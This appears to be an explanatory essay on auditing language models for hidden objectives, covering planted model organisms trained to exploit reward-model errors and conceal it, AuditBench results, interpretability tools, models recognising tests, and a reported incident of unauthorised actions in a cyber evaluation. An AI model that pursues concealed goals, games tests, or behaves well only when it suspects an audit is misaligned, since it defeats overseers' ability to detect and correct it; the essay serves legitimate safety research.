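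Cooney and colleagues argue that a model may need to be aware of the most dangerous goals in many contexts, because otherwise it could not carry out a coherent plan over many separate runs without getting caught. If so, these goals are more likely than habits to lead to detectable lies. But a model can be aware of a goal without saying anything false about it, especially if nobody asks. Auditors therefore have to ask questions that the model could not answer truthfully without revealing the goal.

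If a model sincerely approves of its goal, an auditor could give it a statement such as "Norvik deserves the contract even when its bid is worse" and check whether the probe scores it as true, rather than scoring what the model itself says. They should run the same test with other suppliers' names, and on the model before the suspect training. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes trained on other kinds of statement also worked on ethical ones, so this test has some chance of working. But the auditor would have to suspect Norvik already, and the model would have to represent its preference as a belief.

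## Audits of models with planted objectives

An auditor who has no reason to suspect Norvik needs a way to form hypotheses and then a way to test them. One demanding test is to predict what the model will do on a new task. If a feature in the purchasing assistant's activations reflects a goal of enriching Norvik, the auditor should be able to predict how the assistant will, for example, draft payment terms for the first time. To learn how well auditors do, researchers plant an objective in a model, called a model organism, and have a group of investigators search for it without being told what it is.

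### An objective that extends to untrained behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models. A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. When those scores are wrong, a chatbot can score well with answers that people would not want.

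The researchers invented 52 such errors. For example, the fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers first trained Claude on synthetic documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that described all 52 errors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and left out the other five. They also trained it to conceal this behaviour.

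Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including settings absent from its training. The five omitted errors are therefore the important test. The model exploited these errors much more often than it had after training on the documents alone, which would not be expected if it had only learned 47 separate habits.

The model also exploited reward-model biases that it first encountered in the prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a bias toward blocks of computer code, and then asked it about a different article. The model was more likely to act on such a bias when the article attributed it to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Versions that had never read the synthetic documents exploited these biases far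 less. The model therefore acted on what it had learned about reward models in general.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then audited the model. They had to explain its habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five omitted errors, and list other behaviours with the same cause. An answer counted as correct if it attributed these behaviours to known errors in reward models and identified more than 90% of the 52.

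| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours and forced openings to replies, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights (not used) and training data, no SAEs | Forced openings to replies, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

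All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text they received. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it, so they could answer correctly without predicting the model's behaviour from its internals. Teams 3 and 4 both worked only by querying the model, and the main difference between them was that only Team 3 had the training data. This suggests that access to the data mattered more than access to the weights, although Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few to rank methods.

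The quickest success came from reading SAE features. One researcher ran the model on a sentence saying that the assistant "exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features most active at the full stop. The researcher had to go through almost 200 of them to find one that responded most strongly to documents about reward-model errors. The choice of token mattered, as it does for a probe, because the search would have been much shorter at the word "behaviors".

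Marks and colleagues later found that they hadn't needed the audited model's activations for this. They gave the same sentence to a small, separate model that searches text by meaning, and one of the synthetic documents was the 20th result. The SAE may likewise have matched one text about misbehaving AI to another, without revealing anything hidden in the model.

Searching the data with a recipe that contains misplaced chocolate turns up more recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes such a recipe are better evidence, because they include some for reward-model errors. Two of these error features were also active at the token that opens the assistant's reply, one on 96 and the other on 91 of 100 ordinary queries. This makes that single token, in the middle layer, a candidate location for the objective. However, the researchers thought of looking there only after noticing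 one of the features at that token. An auditor also can't use a feature that is active in nearly every conversation to predict when the model will misbehave.

The causal evidence is harder to interpret. Changing the features affected the odd behaviours, but strengthening the corresponding feature made some of them less likely. The researchers could not explain this and ranked features by the size of the effect, ignoring its direction. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the features as causally responsible for the model adding chocolate to recipes, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that the features influence this behaviour.

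### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

To compare methods on more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each of the 56 AuditBench models 16 times with each set of tools. Using conversation alone, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs (about 37% in their March 2026 blog post).

Three other tools raised this above 50%. Each has a second language model write many varied inputs and collects the audited model's responses:

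| Tool added to conversation | What the audited model does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continues a reply that already has an opening | 51.6% |

Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than conversation. The techniques probably work because training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it says as the assistant. In the earlier auditing game, the model revealed its knowledge of reward-model errors in 0.2% of conversations when speaking as the assistant, 1.2% when writing the user's messages and 11.4% when completing plain text about the assistant. But it also mentioned the errors in 2.4% of texts it wrote from an empty prompt, so the synthetic documents had made this knowledge unusually easy to extract.

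One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. With user sampling, a tool that has the model write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. No tool that reads or changes activations helped with this behaviour.

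Those white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which turns a middle layer's activations into word predictions) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Their value depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it not to confess:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
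|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet replies | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Imitating discreet replies | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Also penalising confessions | Success fell by 3.8 points |

None of these tools was a truthfulness probe, so AuditBench doesn't show how much such a probe would help an auditor. The most similar tool steered the model towards honesty, using a direction computed from honest and dishonest replies. It lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted effort following them up. A probe that only scores the model's denials would not cause false confessions, but its false alarms could mislead an agent in much the same way.

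#### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but doesn't improve the audit. They also tested each tool without the auditing agent, by asking a language model that had been given the answer whether the tool's output pointed to it. A model that has the answer can recognise a clue much more easily than an agent that has to work the answer out.

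One model was trained to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The agent saw an SAE feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the trained behaviour. For another model, an automated summary described the model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Agents also neglected useful tools, never trying plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

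White-box evidence did sometimes help the agent find a model's hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with SAE features about AI governance, and 14 with activation oracles. Prefilling with varied inputs, which doesn't require reading activations, succeeded in 15.

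Even a successful run is limited evidence. In a real audit, nobody would know which of the agent's ten guesses was right, so the auditor would have to turn each into a prediction and test it. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, may also be habits with no goal behind them, and the agent can name a behaviour correctly without finding out whether a goal is behind it.

### Translating activations into sentences

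A probe needs its categories in advance, and an SAE needs someone to interpret its features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to avoid both steps. Their tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives one activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error:

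$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The researchers compare this with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{Variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the text accounts for 70% of the variation. The tools in the study reached 60% to 80%.

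The formula does not require the explanations to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another model. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

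The explanations still contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text. Auditors are more interested in claims about what the model suspects or intends, which can't be checked this way.

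Researchers have to test those claims by checking their predictions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case the question mentioned vodka, but the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that its training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and then found such data.

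#### The audit with and without explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, audit a version of the model that exploits reward-model errors. Using explanations and conversation with the model, the agent could identify the cause without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not done this reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models.

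Explanations also raised the success rate when the agent could search all the training data. They added nothing when the agent could search only the pretraining text, because it quickly found the synthetic documents. SAEs trained on general text didn't reliably help under any of these conditions. They had features for individual errors, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward-model error.

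Two details make the comparison less clear-cut. The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the old rubric undervalued, but this change favours tools that produce such evidence. Explanations also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. They helped it explain behaviour it had already seen more than predict new behaviour.

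It is also unclear whether the information came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held what that model had learned about reward-model errors. Given an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it could have supplied the rest from those weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser may infer more than an activation contains. A control could give it activations from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not trained on the documents. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model errors, that information would have come from the verbaliser. This might not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it would undermine a claim about where the information was located.

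The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Those from a layer two thirds of the way through did not, although they often named specific errors. The model may represent the general reason first and the particular behaviour later. An auditor who used only the later layer would have found specific errors without learning that they were connected to reward models.

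The method also requires a lot of computation. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so researchers can't apply the method to every token of a long task the way they can with a linear probe.

### Traces of narrow training

In all these audits, researchers planted the behaviour by training on a concentrated set of examples or documents, which may leave traces that an accidental goal would not. Minder and colleagues looked for such traces in the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, the same kind of direction that Syed computed for insecure code. Adding a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations often revealed what the model had learned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent using such differences also identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt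 the model.

Suppose a developer planted the purchasing assistant's goal by training it on thousands of documents about Norvik. The average difference might then make the assistant mention suppliers in a reply about gardening. This would be a useful lead to the subject of the training, but it wouldn't show where the goal affects a decision. Such traces of training may also have inflated the scores of some probes for hidden objectives and planted triggers.

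In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They built 61 models using up to seven training methods per quirk, and 96 more by distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's replies.

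A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. In nearly all cases, these rates were within six percentage points of a reference model. They then applied activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and a variant of it. The table shows how often an investigator who used an activation oracle identified the quirk:

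| How the model acquired its quirk | Success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

The distilled models behaved much like their teachers, but their internals were far harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in a model's internals. A distilled model learns only from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it doesn't pick up that trace.

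Adding the quirk during one of the stages that had originally turned the model into an assistant made the training more realistic, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Changing only the source of the training data could also make the same quirk easier or harder to find, but shuffling the data made little difference.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated examples into the training data reliably made a quirk harder to read, but the new study found no consistent effect. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles less accurate in two comparisons, more accurate in two and about the same in four. A developer therefore can't assume that diluting the data makes a test realistic.

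All these models had about a billion parameters, and none had a dangerous goal or a reason to conceal anything, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. Still, an auditing tool's score on one model with a planted objective is weak evidence of its score on another that behaves the same way. The methods also worked best when the investigator could compare a model with its original version. If a goal arose during a deployed model's main training, there may be no version without it to compare against.

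### Models that recognise a test

A planted quirk usually appears whenever it is relevant to the prompt, even in a test, but a model with a goal of its own might behave well whenever it suspects an audit.

Signs of test awareness can also appear in a model's activations but not in its written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model receives information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

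Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the model as recognising a test if any explanation referred to one. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations met this standard. In seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. The method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

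These percentages are the share of conversations flagged, not how strongly the model believed it was being tested. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 50 independent explanations would flag about 5% of conversations. The method can also miss real suspicion. Across the whole blackmail evaluation, it detected recognition of the test less often than the model openly expressed it, because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

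Comparisons between conditions are more informative. When the researchers rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the model's measured recognition of being tested fell or stayed the same in every evaluation. Adding a direction for being tested raised this measure in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. An auditor could subtract such a direction to see whether the model behaves worse, but should fit it on several kinds of prompt because these directions can depend heavily on the surrounding prompt.

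The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. Lowering the newer models' recognition of the test could help to settle this. If the unauthorised actions returned, the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, whereas if they stayed rare, better training would be the more likely reason.

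### Ruling out a hidden objective in a deployed model

When researchers plant an objective, they can at least count how often auditors miss it. These rates show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit would find it 58% of the time, the best average in AuditBench, with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance is still

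$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%$$

For the hardest AuditBench models, which were trained on demonstrations and then penalised for confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden objective only to about 8%. Nobody knows whether a real objective would be easier or harder to find than either group of planted behaviours.

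A developer therefore has to combine audits with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The report separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and claims that the expected harm from it is low. A goal that shows only on large contracts would belong in this category. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

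METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

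The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Their reason for expecting low risk will weaken as models become more capable. A developer would then need much stronger evidence about what its models are trying to do.
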